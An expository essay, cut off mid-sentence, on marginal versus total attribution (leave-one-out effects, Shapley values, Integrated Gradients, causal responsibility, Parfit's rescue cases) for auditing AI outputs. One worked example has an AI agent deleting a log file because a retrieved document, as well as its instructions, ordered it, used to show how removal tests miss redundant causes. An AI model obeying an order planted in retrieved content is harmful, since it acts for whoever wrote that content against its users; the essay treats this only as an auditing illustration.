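# What would change an AI system's output and what accounts for it: marginal and total attribution in safety audits

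## Two questions about an output, and when their answers differ

Attribution means tracing an AI system's output back to what produced it, which may be the words of a prompt, the internal parts of a neural network, the examples in the training data, the rewards that shaped the system, or the other agents in a team. Separate research communities grew up around several of these sources, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers use much the same techniques on inputs, training data and network components, such as removing an item and seeing how the output changes, or taking a gradient.

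Safety auditors use attribution tools to find out why a system did something. This can mean finding out what would have changed the output, with everything else left as it was, or how the whole output divides among the things that produced it. The two answers can be far apart, and it is easy to misread a number computed for one question as an answer to the other.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, took records of 71,938 loans from the lending platform Lending Club, trained a model on most of them to predict default, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a predicted chance of default above 23 percent. One refused applicant, "Loan 4", had asked for 12,372 dollars more than the average loan and earned 15,065 dollars less than the average borrower. If the applicant can change only these two facts, there are two right answers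 to why the lender refused. One is that the lender would have approved the loan if either the amount or the income had been average. The other is that the loan's size and the low income each account for half of the refusal. This second answer comes from SHAP, a popular tool for scoring a model's inputs, which gave each of the two a weight of 0.5.

The researchers then made the lender stricter by lowering the threshold by 2.5 percentage points. The applicant now has to both ask for less and earn more, but the SHAP weights are still 0.5 and 0.5.

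Fernández-Loría and colleagues treat this as a weakness of importance weights as explanations of decisions. A milder criticism seems fairer, since the weights are correct but answer a question the applicant did not ask. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) use almost the same example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, where a loan applicant wants to know whether earning more would be sufficient. They argue that whoever provides an explanation should state up front what a reader can and cannot conclude from it.

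### The two questions, defined

The output is a function $f(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ of $n$ factors, and $x$ denotes their actual values. The *baseline* $x'$ is the reference case we compare against when explaining the output, such as an empty input, an average case, or a default action. In the loan example, $f$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. The baseline is an applicant with an average loan amount and income, whom the lender approves.

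The *marginal question* is: what would the output have been if this one factor had been different and all else had stayed as it was? "Different" covers two cases that people often run together. For a tiny change the answer is the derivative, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, at the actual values. For the removal of a whole item it is the *leave-one-out effect*,

$$L_i = f(x) - f(x_1,\dots,x'_i,\dots,x_n),$$

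the drop in the output when factor $i$ alone goes back to its baseline value. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the trade-off. A derivative needs no reference value, but it covers only infinitesimal changes. Switching a factor off is closer to what people usually want to know, but then somebody has to decide what "off" means.

Answers to the two questions can rank factors in opposite orders, even in a linear model. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, imagine two investments whose total value after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But removing the first investment would reduce the final 115,000 dollars by 105,000,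 while removing the second would reduce it by only 10,000.

The *total question* is: how much of the gap between the actual output and the baseline output belongs to each factor? An answer is a list of shares $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ with

$$\phi_1+\dots+\phi_n = f(x)-f(x').$$

This property is called *completeness*, or efficiency in game theory. Leave-one-out effects need not satisfy it. Completeness is also a weak requirement, since assigning the entire gap to the first factor satisfies it. Choosing among complete divisions requires a further principle, and whether interacting causes have true shares of an outcome is a separate dispute.

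The answer to the total question also depends on the baseline. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) give the example of $f = x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), each factor has a share of 1/2. Against (1, 0), the shares are 0 and 1, because the first factor already had its actual value in the baseline and only the second has changed. The model and the output are the same in both cases, so an auditor's report of the shares is incomplete without the baseline.

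The choice of $f$ matters just as much. Fernández-Loría and colleagues build a score, $A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$, for a system that acts whenever the score reaches 1. With all three factors present, the score is 22, and $A_3$ has the largest share, with 10 against 6 each for the other two. Yet $A_3$ has no influence on the decision, because it adds to the score only when $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those is enough to reach the threshold. Auditors of a harmful action should therefore state whether they are explaining the action or a score behind it.

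### Redundancy and joint necessity

Suppose an AI agent deletes a log file, and both its instructions and a document it retrieved contained an order to delete it. If either order alone would have been enough, the case is one of *redundancy*, which philosophers call overdetermination. If the agent deletes the file only when both orders are present, the case is one of *joint necessity*. Let the output be 1 if the agent deletes the file and 0 if it does not, and let the baseline be the case in which neither order is present.

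| | Redundancy | Joint necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither order | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one order only | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both orders | 1 | 1 |
| Leave-one-out effect of each | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of the leave-one-out effects | 0 | 2 |
| Shapley share of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The gap to explain is 1 in both columns. The leave-one-out effects add up to 0 in one and 2 in the other.

To calculate the last row, we add the factors to the baseline one at a time, crediting each with the change it makes when added. We do this for every possible order, then average each factor's credits. If the factors are redundant, the first one added gets a credit of 1 and the second gets 0, and if they are jointly necessary, these credits are reversed. Each factor comes first in one of the two orders, so its average is 1/2 in both cases.

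The two loan thresholds correspond to these two columns. Under the original threshold, a refusal required both a large loan and a low income, so changing either one reversed it. Under the stricter threshold, either one was enough for a refusal.

The left column is the dangerous one for an auditor. A *removal test* takes a factor away and checks whether the behaviour goes. Applied to the instructions and the document in turn, it would detect neither, even though both contained the order. An *addition test* supplies a factor without the others and checks whether the behaviour appears. It would detect both factors in the left column but neither in the right, where the removal test works. The shares are identical in the two columns, so nobody can work back from "half each" to what would have prevented the deletion. With two factors, the auditor can solve this by reporting all four outputs, which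 takes little effort and loses no information. With more factors, the difference between the columns grows. If each of $n$ factors would have been enough alone, all the leave-one-out effects are zero; if all $n$ are necessary, the effects sum to $n$ times the gap, yet the shares are $1/n$ each in both cases.

### A product of three factors

In most real systems, which are not all-or-nothing, the discrepancy is a matter of degree. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) gives the example of a firm that buys a good abroad. Its spending is $a\cdot p\cdot c$: the amount bought, the price per unit in foreign currency, and the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, $a$ goes from 4 to 5, $p$ from 1 to 12 and $c$ from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The manufacturing department is responsible for the amount and the procurement department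 for the price, so the firm wants to know how much of the 86 to attribute to each department.

Returning one factor at a time to its old value, while the other two keep their new ones, reduces spending by 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate. Each figure correctly answers a marginal question, but together they come to 130.5, so a firm that used them to apportion blame would assign about 50% more than the actual increase. Starting from the old quarter and changing one factor at a time gives too little. The amount alone adds 1, the price 44 and the exchange rate 2, for a total of 47.

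Splitting the 86 into pieces shows why. The three changes acting alone produce 47. Another 33.5 comes from pairs of changes multiplying each other: 11 from amount and price, 0.5 from amount and exchange rate, and 22 from price and exchange rate. The last 5.5 exists only because all three changed. Making one change at a time from the old quarter misses every joint piece. Undoing one change at a time from the new quarter counts each pairwise piece twice and the three-way piece three times, because undoing any change involved in a piece removes the whole piece, for a total of 47 + 67 + 16.5 = 130.5.

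An easy way to get an exact total is to change the inputs one after another without putting any back. Banks do this when two runs of a loss forecast disagree, and Mei and Lin (2026) call it walk analysis in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*. The changes in output at each step must add up to the gap between the two outputs, because each step starts where the last one ended. But the credit each input gets depends on the order of the changes, as the six possible walks for the firm show.

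| Order of change | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| amount, price, rate | 1 | 55 | 30 | 86 |
| amount, rate, price | 1 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 86 |
| price, amount, rate | 12 | 44 | 30 | 86 |
| price, rate, amount | 18 | 44 | 24 | 86 |
| rate, amount, price | 1.5 | 82.5 | 2 | 86 |
| rate, price, amount | 18 | 66 | 2 | 86 |
| Average | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |

The exchange rate is responsible for 2 or for 30 depending on when the analyst gets to it. Nothing about the firm favours one order over another, so the natural move is to average. The bottom row holds the *Shapley values*, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition among its members. For any number of factors the formula is

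$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all factors, $S$ is any group of them that leaves out factor $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output when the factors in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The bracketed term is the change in output when factor $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the factors in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. So the Shapley value is the average change in output from adding factor $i$, taken over all possible orders. In each order, the changes from all the factors add up to the gap between the actual and baseline outputs, so the Shapley values do too.

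The rule splits each joint piece above equally among the factors that made it. The amount gets its own 1, plus half of 11, half of 0.5 and a third of 5.5, for a total of 8.6.

Sarpong and Commey outline a proof that equal splitting follows from four conditions: the shares are complete, interchangeable factors have equal shares, a factor that never changes anything has a share of zero, and the shares for a sum of two functions are the sums of the shares for each. Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. The conditions don't determine the baseline or the list of factors, and Mei and Lin warn that grouping several changes into one factor can hide interactions among them. An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^n$ combinations of factors, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about twenty features. Tools such as SHAP mostly estimate the values by sampling.

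### When the two questions have the same answer

The difficulty goes away if the factors do not interact. A function is additive when it is a sum of separate terms, $f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_n(x_n)$. Removing factor $i$ then takes away $f_i(x_i)-f_i(x'_i)$, whatever values the other factors have. The factor gets the same credit in every order of arrival, and its leave-one-out effect equals its share. Sun and Sundararajan prove that for such functions only one complete division of credit gives irrelevant factors nothing and respects sums.

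Derivatives need a stronger condition, because multiplying a factor's derivative by its change recovers the factor's share only if the function is linear. In $x_1^2+x_2^2$, with both factors at 3 and a baseline of zero, each share is 9, but each derivative is 6, and multiplying it by the change of 3 gives 18. Ancona and colleagues proved a similar result for the five attribution methods they compared. Adding up a method's scores predicts the effect of removing any group of features only if the model behaves linearly.

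There is one well-known exception, though it rescues only the sum. A function is homogeneous of degree $k$ if multiplying every factor by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^k$. Euler's theorem then states that

$$x_1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}+\dots+x_n\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_n}=k\,f(x).$$

When $k=1$, multiplying each input's amount by its derivative and adding the products gives exactly the output, so the products divide the whole output among the inputs, relative to a baseline of zero. For example, someone who walks 3 kilometres east and then 4 north ends up 5 kilometres from the start, and doubling both legs doubles the distance, so $k=1$. The derivatives are 0.6 and 0.8, and the products are 1.8 and 3.2, which add up to 5. Leave-one-out effects don't add up to the output even in this case. Without the eastward leg the walker would be 4 kilometres away, and without the northward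 leg 3, so the effects are 1 and 2, which add up to only 3 of the 5 kilometres.

The Shapley values for the same walk are 2 and 3, not 1.8 and 3.2, though both pairs add up to the full distance of 5. The shares of 1.8 and 3.2 come from the Aumann–Shapley method, which adds up small marginal effects along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. When applied to neural networks, this method is called Integrated Gradients. Sun and Sundararajan show that the two methods agree exactly when the function is additive, or a sum of products in which no factor appears twice, or a mixture of these. The firm's spending is such a product, so both methods give 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1. The distance walked has none of these forms, so each factor's share depends on the method.

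Derivatives are a particularly poor way to divide a product's value among its factors. In $2\times 3\times 10=60$, the derivatives with respect to the three factors are 30, 20 and 6. Multiplying each derivative by its factor gives 60 every time, for a total of 180, three times the output. This happens because a product of $n$ factors is homogeneous of degree $n$, so these terms always add up to $n$ times the output. The derivative with respect to one factor is the output divided by that factor, so among positive factors the smallest always has the largest derivative. This is useful for deciding which factor to increase, since adding 1 to the 2 raises the output by 30. But it doesn't explain how much each factor contributed to the 60, because the three factors are equally indispensable and their Shapley shares are 20 each.

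### The word "marginal"

Game theorists accurately call the bracket in the Shapley formula a marginal contribution. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes the Shapley value as a weighted average of leave-one-out scores across all the smaller models one could build from subsets of the features. This average does not answer the marginal question, because only one of its terms, with a weight of $1/n$, concerns the situation that occurred, in which every other factor is present. The other terms concern situations that never arose. For example, the exchange rate's Shapley share of the firm's extra spending is 15.1, but spending would have been 30 lower if the rate had not changed.

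A factor can have a positive Shapley value even though removing it changes nothing, and a Shapley value of zero even though removing it changes the output. *MinShap* (2026), on choosing features for a model, describes a chain in which the first variable influences the second, the second influences the third, and the third influences the outcome. Once the third is known, the first adds nothing, so its leave-one-out effect is zero. It can still have a positive Shapley value because it is informative when the others are missing. Anyone who chose features by their Shapley values would therefore keep some that add nothing. Fernández-Loría and colleagues constructed the reverse case, a decision that flips if any one of three factors is removed, although the third factor's Shapley value is zero. That factor's contributions are positive in some orders and negative in others, and they cancel. Doubts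 of this kind lie behind the complaint in *Feature Importance* (2023) that nobody can say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means.

The SHAP literature also uses "marginal" in a second, unrelated sense. Computing $v(S)$ for a model's input features requires filling in the features outside $S$, and *shapr* (2025), which documents a software package, separates "marginal" from "conditional" Shapley values by the method used. In the marginal version, the missing features take values from the general population, whatever the known features are. In the conditional version, they take values typical of cases that share the known features. If a low income is known and the loan amount is missing, the marginal version averages over everyone's loans, while the conditional version averages over the loans of people with low incomes. The two versions agree when the features are independent but can differ otherwise,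 and *shapr* warns that the marginal version can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the most widely used packages take the marginal perspective, so an auditor may well see the phrase "marginal SHAP value" in a report. It refers to a share of the gap, computed by filling in missing features from the general population, and the auditor cannot infer from it what would have happened if the feature had been different.

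## Difference-makers, causes and shares of an outcome

The Shapley rule will divide any outcome among any list of factors, whether or not the outcome has real shares. Moral philosophers have argued over whether outcomes have real shares, mostly by imagining groups of people who save or kill somebody together. In these cases we know all the facts, and it is usually clear what each person ought to do, so we can check a way of giving credit against what we know they ought to do.

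### Two rescue missions

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a hundred miners trapped in a shaft as flood water rises. If four people stand on a platform, their weight will raise a lift and save everyone. Four people are ready to do it. You could join them, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself.

Parfit uses the case against what he calls the share-of-the-total view. The argument runs as follows.

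1. On this view, the good you do in a group is your equal share of what the group achieves.
2. You ought to do whatever does the most good.
3. If you join, five people save a hundred lives and your share is twenty. If you go elsewhere, you save ten.
4. So you ought to join.
5. But the other four would have saved the miners without you. A hundred people live if you join, and 110 live if you don't.

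The conclusion in step 4 costs ten lives. Few people who care about consequences would give up step 2, so Parfit rejects step 1.

A defender of shares might subtract from your share whatever your joining takes from the others' shares. Each of the four would have had a share of 25 lives without you, but has 20 with you. Your joining reduces their shares by 20 lives in total, which cancels your own share of 20, so you should save the ten instead.

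Parfit's second mission shows that this repair fails. There are only four possible rescuers, including you, and the hundred miners will die unless all four take part. You could instead save fifty other people on your own. Your share if you join is 25, and you reduce nobody else's share, so the repaired view still implies that you should save the fifty and let the hundred die. You get the right answer only if you also count what you add to the others' shares. Joining raises each of the other three shares from 0 to 25, which adds 75 to your own 25 for a total of 100.

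After both repairs, each of the four rescuers counts as saving a hundred lives. That comes to 400 for a hundred miners, and Parfit accepts that this is no longer a share view at all. The same thing would happen with any complete division. Let $T$ be the total with you and $T'$ the total without you, and let $s_j$ and $s'_j$ be person $j$'s share in each case. Your share plus all the changes you cause in other people's shares is

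$$s_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(s_j-s'_j)=T-T',$$

which is your leave-one-out effect. The equation doesn't require equal shares. It holds for Shapley values too, so anyone who corrects them in this way ends up back at the marginal question.

Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, agrees that dividing the total by the size of the group doesn't help you decide what to do. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) says that people still do it, and gives a simpler case. Two people together save two lives, and neither would have saved anyone alone. Each should count both lives, even though their counts add up to four.

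Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, had already made a similar argument using thresholds instead of lifts. In the example, a benefit requires at least sixty of a hundred people to take part, and eighty do. Nobody gets any credit if we count *marginal consequences*, because the other seventy-nine would have been enough, but each participant gets one-eightieth of the credit if we count *contributory consequences*.

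Regan then gives two cases in which contributory credit leads somebody called Jones astray. In both, Jones could produce 1 unit of good alone.

| | Benefit | Others taking part | Jones's contributory credit for joining | What joining really adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 110 | 99 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Second case | 50 | 59 | 0.83 | 50 |

Under contributory credit, Jones should join in the first case, where joining would waste effort, and stay away in the second, where joining would secure the whole benefit.

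Regan thinks that people choosing an act don't need to allocate consequences. Jones needs to know which acts are available, what future would follow each one, and how valuable each future would be. The philosopher Peter Singer had worried that marginal reasoning could leave a benefit unconnected to anything anyone did. Regan answers that the benefit has too many explanations, since any sixty of the ninety-nine participants would account for it.

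### Harms that no single act makes worse

Marginal reasoning looks much worse when X and Y shoot somebody at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither shot made a difference, given the other. Parfit (1984) thought it absurd to conclude that neither gunman acted wrongly, so he added the principle that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

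He then had to say which acts belong to the set. The victim would have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Fred Astaire is not one of the killers. Parfit therefore chose the smallest group of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This works for the gunmen, but it doesn't pick out a single group in a third rescue mission, where five people stand on a platform that needs only four. The miners would have died if any two of the five had stayed away, so there are ten smallest groups. Parfit acknowledged that the principle needed more.

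Four years later, in the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew the earlier argument, writing, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". The draft separates what an act brought about from what the person had reason to expect. A gunman who doesn't know about the other has every reason to think he is about to shorten someone's life, and that is enough to make him blameworthy, whether or not we mention the group. If the two agreed to shoot together, each did something wrong when he agreed, because the other's shot still depended on him at that point.

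The case is hardest when there was no agreement and each gunman was certain the other would fire. Parfit says only that the answer depends on why they fired. For example, they may have been obeying orders, or each may have wanted to shield the other from having been the killer. This seems thin, and someone who thinks both plainly did wrong may prefer the 1984 principle despite its difficulties.

Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argues that the 1984 chapter was inconsistent, because its case against shares implies that merely taking part counts for nothing, while its treatment of the gunmen implies that taking part can matter. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics is not about the Worth of Mere Participation*, suggests a way to resolve the inconsistency. On this view, each gunman belongs to the group because his shot is causally connected to the death,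 which is possible even if the shot doesn't affect whether the death occurs. If this is right, asking what caused an outcome is different from asking what would have changed it or how much of it belongs to each contributor.

### Causing something without making a difference

The usual first test for a cause in law is the *but-for test*, under which A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. For a single event this is the marginal question, and by this test neither gunman is a cause. Parfit's draft quotes the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote that in such cases the test "must break down altogether" unless one also considers which conditions are sufficient.

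Petersson considers whether describing the effect more precisely would fix the but-for test. Suppose X gives the victim a slow poison, and Y shoots the victim dead before it works. Without the shot the victim would still have died that evening, so by the plain but-for test Y's shot did not cause the death. The philosopher David Lewis proposed asking instead whether the death would have happened at the same time and in the same way without the shot. Y's shot then counts as a cause, but the new test also wrongly counts a breeze that nudged the bullet very slightly. Nor does it help with the two gunmen who fire together, if either bullet alone would have killed in the same way at the same moment.

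The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on Hart and Honoré, gave a better test in 1985. A condition is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS). The conditions in the set must all have actually held, and together they must be enough for the effect, but not without the candidate. When we test X's shot, we leave Y's shot out of the set. X's shot and the victim's position in the line of fire are enough for a death, but the position alone is not, so X's shot is a cause. The same reasoning, with X's shot left out, makes Y's shot a cause too.

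The poisoning is harder for NESS. A dose of poison and a body with no antidote look like a sufficient set, which would make X a cause of a death by shooting. One can reply that the set was not sufficient, because the bullet arrived first, but to know that we must already know how the death came about, which is what we wanted the test to tell us.

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl dealt with this by modeling the process as a set of relevant variables, with an equation for how each depends on the others. Under their 2005 definition, a candidate is a cause of an effect if it passes four checks.

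1. The candidate and the effect both happened.
2. We can find some setting of the other variables, possibly different from their actual values, in which changing the candidate changes the effect.
3. In that setting, the effect still happens if the candidate stays as it was. This must remain true even if we return any of the variables between the candidate and the effect to their actual values.
4. The candidate has no superfluous parts.

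The third check makes sure that the imagined setting isn't itself the cause. To see how it works, we can describe the poisoning with four variables: whether X gave the poison, whether Y fired, whether the poison took effect, and whether the victim died. The poison takes effect only if X gave it and Y didn't fire. The victim dies if Y fired or the poison took effect.

The shot is a cause because, if we hold fixed the fact that the poison did not take effect, the victim dies with the shot and lives without it. The poison makes a difference only if we imagine that Y never fired. In that setting, the third check lets us set "the poison took effect" back to its actual value, which is no. The victim then lives even though X gave the poison, so the poison fails the check. The case of the two simultaneous gunmen is symmetric. If we imagine that Y held fire, X's shot determines whether the victim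 dies, and vice versa.

This verdict depends on which variables the modeller chooses. If the modeller leaves out whether the poison took effect, the model contains only a shot and a poison, each enough to kill, and X becomes as much a cause as Y.

### A vote of eleven to nothing

In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern turned the yes-or-no verdict into a number, the *degree of responsibility*. The degree is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the candidate decisive. A factor that is already decisive has $k=0$ and a degree of 1, and a factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

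Their standard example is an election with eleven voters that a candidate wins 11–0. Switching any single vote would not have changed the result. If five of the other voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and the remaining vote would have been decisive, so $k=5$ and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the baseline for the Shapley shares is everyone voting against the candidate, each voter's share is 1/11, because the eleven voters are interchangeable. If the candidate had won 6–5, each of the six supporters would have a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 1/6.

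| For each supporter | Won 11–0 | Won 6–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 1 |
| Cause, by the 2005 definition | yes | yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 1 |
| Shapley share | 1/11 | 1/6 |
| Sum of the degrees of responsibility | 11/6 | 6 |
| Sum of the Shapley shares | 1 | 1 |

The five people who voted against in the close election score zero on every measure. The fraction 1/6 appears twice in the table with unrelated meanings. In the landslide, it means a vote was five changes away from being decisive. In the close election, it means six people share the victory equally, although any of them could have prevented it alone.

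The degree of responsibility measures how far a factor was from making a difference, so it is closer to the marginal question than to a share of the outcome. It is easy to mistake for a share because it usually lies between 0 and 1 and falls as more people join in. Unlike the Shapley shares of two factors, it distinguishes redundancy from joint necessity. The two gunmen each have a degree of 1/2, and the four people needed for Parfit's second mission each have a degree of 1.

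Halpern's 2015 revision of the definition of a cause lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, so we can't imagine five voters switching. No single vote then counts as a cause of the 11–0 win, but any six votes together do, and there are 462 such groups. The revision comes close to Parfit's discarded idea of the smallest group whose members could have changed the outcome by acting differently, but it allows many smallest groups where Parfit wanted one.

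### Whether an outcome has shares

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that interacting causes have no separate contributions to measure. If two men lay bricks for a wall, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each is responsible for. Lewontin was attacking claims that some percentage of a human trait comes from genes and the rest from the environment. Those percentages divide up the variation in a particular population, and he argued that they can change with the population even if genes and environments affect the trait in exactly the same way as before.

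Suppose a plant grows ten centimetres taller if it has both a certain gene and good soil, but gains nothing from either alone. In a field where half the plants have the gene and 90% have good soil, independently of each other, the gene accounts for 82% of the variation in height, the soil for 9%, and their interaction for the remaining 9%. In a field where 90% have the gene and half have good soil, the gene accounts for 9% and the soil for 82%, even though the plant's biology is the same.

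Shapley values avoid this problem, since they can explain one plant against a stated baseline. For a plant with both advantages, compared with one that has neither, the gene and the soil get five centimetres each. But this equal split comes only from the rule about interchangeable factors, and no further study of the plant could confirm or correct it, so Lewontin's objection still seems to apply.

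Some outcomes do have shares, as with the men who each lay bricks, but shares are uncontroversial only when the factors are additive. Parfit gives a case in which a thousand people each pour a pint of water into a cart that will carry it to a thousand thirsty men. Each pint adds a thousandth of a pint to every man's drink, no matter how many others contribute, so each person's share is what that person's act adds. In his 1988 draft, Parfit accepts talk of shares only when the average and marginal effects are the same, as they are here. Suppose instead that the cart holds only a thousand pints and 1,250 people pour. The average contribution is now 0.8 of a pint, but each person's marginal contribution is nothing, because without it one pint less would have spilled.

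For everything else, completeness may be the wrong goal. Some researchers who study attribution in neural networks take this view of Integrated Gradients, the Aumann–Shapley method applied to such networks. They doubt that any sensible method delivers completeness, in networks or in decisions generally. Defenders of completeness reply that without some such constraint, scores have no fixed scale and so are hardly attributions. That is a fair point, but there are other ways to fix a scale. In the earlier example of the firm whose spending rose by 86, one could report 47 from the three changes each acting alone and 39 that arose only from combinations. These amounts also add up to 86, and nobody has to decide how to divide the 39 among the departments.

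Shares also depend on how we count the contributors. Sempere's *Shapley values* describes a government that vaccinates 30% of a state's ten million people. A small charity sends out reminders, and the rate rises to 35%. The reminders would be useless without the government's clinics, so the charity gets half of the extra 500,000 vaccinations, or 250,000. If we describe the government as ten separate agencies, all of them necessary, the charity is one of eleven contributors and gets only about 45,000 for the same work.

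*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) discusses a puzzle by Ozzie Gooen that takes this further. Emma could save 30 drowning puppies alone, and with Phil's help she saves 50, so her Shapley share is 40 and his is 10. But Emma's parents were necessary too. If we include both of them, Emma and each parent get 15 and Phil gets 5. Including her grandparents would shrink the shares again, and we can decide where to stop only by considering the purpose of the exercise.

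### Choosing an act and dividing the credit

Sempere nevertheless argues that Shapley values are a better guide to doing good than leave-one-out effects, which charity evaluators call counterfactual impact. Suppose Alice and Bob have 1,000 dollars each. Project P costs 2,000 dollars and produces 15 units of good. Projects Q and R cost 1,000 dollars each and produce 10 units each. If both donors fund P, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P needs both donations. If Alice funds Q and Bob funds R, each has an impact of 10. Donors maximising counterfactual impact would therefore choose P and produce 15 units instead of the 20 they could have produced with Q and R. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 if they fund P and 10 if they fund Q and R, so donors maximising Shapley value would choose the better outcome.

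The argument looks less convincing once we write down all the combinations.

| Total good | Bob funds P | Bob funds R |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds P | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds Q | 10 | 20 |

Alice does best by funding P if Bob is funding P, and by funding Q if he is funding R. Marginal reasoning gives her the right answer in each column. The comparison of 15 with 10 in Sempere's argument is wrong because it changes both Alice's and Bob's choices, going from one corner of the table to the opposite one, but treats the result as Alice's impact alone. If they can decide together, they should compare the totals, 15 and 20, which they can do without knowing anybody's share.

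Regan had studied this kind of problem, in which two people each do the best they can, given what the other does, and still miss a better outcome that they could reach only by both changing. Parfit's draft treats it as a problem of prediction. Each person should work out what the other is likely to do, and where one outcome is clearly best for everybody, both can expect the other to aim for it. Sempere's larger example has the same structure. Twenty people can each do 10 units of good alone or join a project worth 100 that needs all of them. Once nineteen have committed, the twentieth should join, although the Shapley share would be only 5.

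The philosopher Toby Ord made this objection to Sempere, who quotes it in the 2020 essay. If Bob has already paid his 1,000 dollars to P, Alice can produce 15 units or 10, and a simple use of Shapley values leads her to produce 10. Ord suggests treating settled decisions as background and applying Shapley values only among people whose decisions are still "live". Sempere replies that this invites manipulation, because somebody who knows how Ord reasons can commit early to a pet cause and draw Ord's money to it. That is a real danger for a large donor who deals with the same people every year. But the donor can include a reputation for giving way among the consequences of giving way when comparing futures.

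Sempere also applies Shapley values to Parfit's two missions and gets the right advice, by counting what you could have done elsewhere. In the first mission, any four rescuers are worth 100 and any smaller group that includes you is worth 10. All five together are worth 110 if you leave and 100 if you join. Your Shapley value is 28 for leaving and 26 for joining. In the second mission, it is 50 for leaving and 62.5 for joining.

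The Shapley values rank your options correctly because your choice affects only one number in the calculation, the value of the full group, which enters your Shapley value with a weight of $1/n$. The difference of 10 lives in the first mission therefore becomes 10/5, or 2, and the difference of 50 lives in the second becomes 50/4, or 12.5. Each result is the marginal difference divided by the size of the group, so you could have compared the marginal differences directly.

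*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* began by calling the Shapley value the indisputably correct way to think about cooperation. Readers disagreed, and one gave an example in which three teams can each try to develop a vaccine worth 8 units, at a cost of 2 per team and with an independent 50% chance of success. The expected net value is 2 with one team or two, but only 1 with three, because the third team adds 1 unit of expected benefit and costs 2. Each of the three still has a positive Shapley value of 1/3, so if the teams treated that as a reason to go ahead, all three would. Another reader suggested using Shapley values only to assign credit, and the author conceded that they are "the wrong tool" for deciding what to fund.

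Assigning credit afterwards is a different task, and it can require completeness. Sempere imagines that you have promised a million dollars for the death of an enemy, and that two gunmen kill him with simultaneous shots. If either shot alone would have killed him, paying each gunman according to his leave-one-out effect would give them nothing. If both shots were needed, it would give them a million each. You owe one million in total, and splitting it equally seems fair.

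In his draft, Parfit denies that there is a fixed quantity of blame for people to share out, and says that the two murderers don't each deserve half the blame of a single one. American law treats harms that can't sensibly be divided in a similar way. Eggleston quotes a standard statement of the rule that each of two sufficient causes is responsible for the entire harm.

Rewards are more complicated, because people respond to them. Sempere compares two cases. In one, Peter hears of a good project and phones Anna, who provides all the money and work. In the other, Pamela phones Anna and then does half of everything. Neither project would have happened without the phone call, so Peter and Pamela get the same Shapley share, and a scheme that paid by it would reward Peter for doing very little. Leave-one-out effects can be even easier to exploit. Suppose X kills somebody whose life is worth 100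 units, and Y brings the victim back to life. X's leave-one-out effect is 0, since Y repairs the damage, and Y's is 100. Gooen points out that the two could repeat this a hundred times and ask for payment each time. Their Shapley values are −50 and 50, so a scheme that paid by those would owe the pair nothing in total.

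## Attributing an output to parts of the input

A trained model is easier to study than a group of rescuers because an auditor can change its input and run it again. The factors are now the *features* of a single input, such as the income on a loan application, the pixels of a scan or the words of a prompt, and $f$ is a number the model computes from them. Dozens of methods give each feature a score. Some scores measure marginal attribution and others measure total attribution, but both kinds look the same on a heatmap.

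### Changing the input

The *gradient* method scores each feature by its derivative, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, at the actual input. It is cheap, since one backward pass through a network gives the derivatives for every feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how it can mislead, using the function

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

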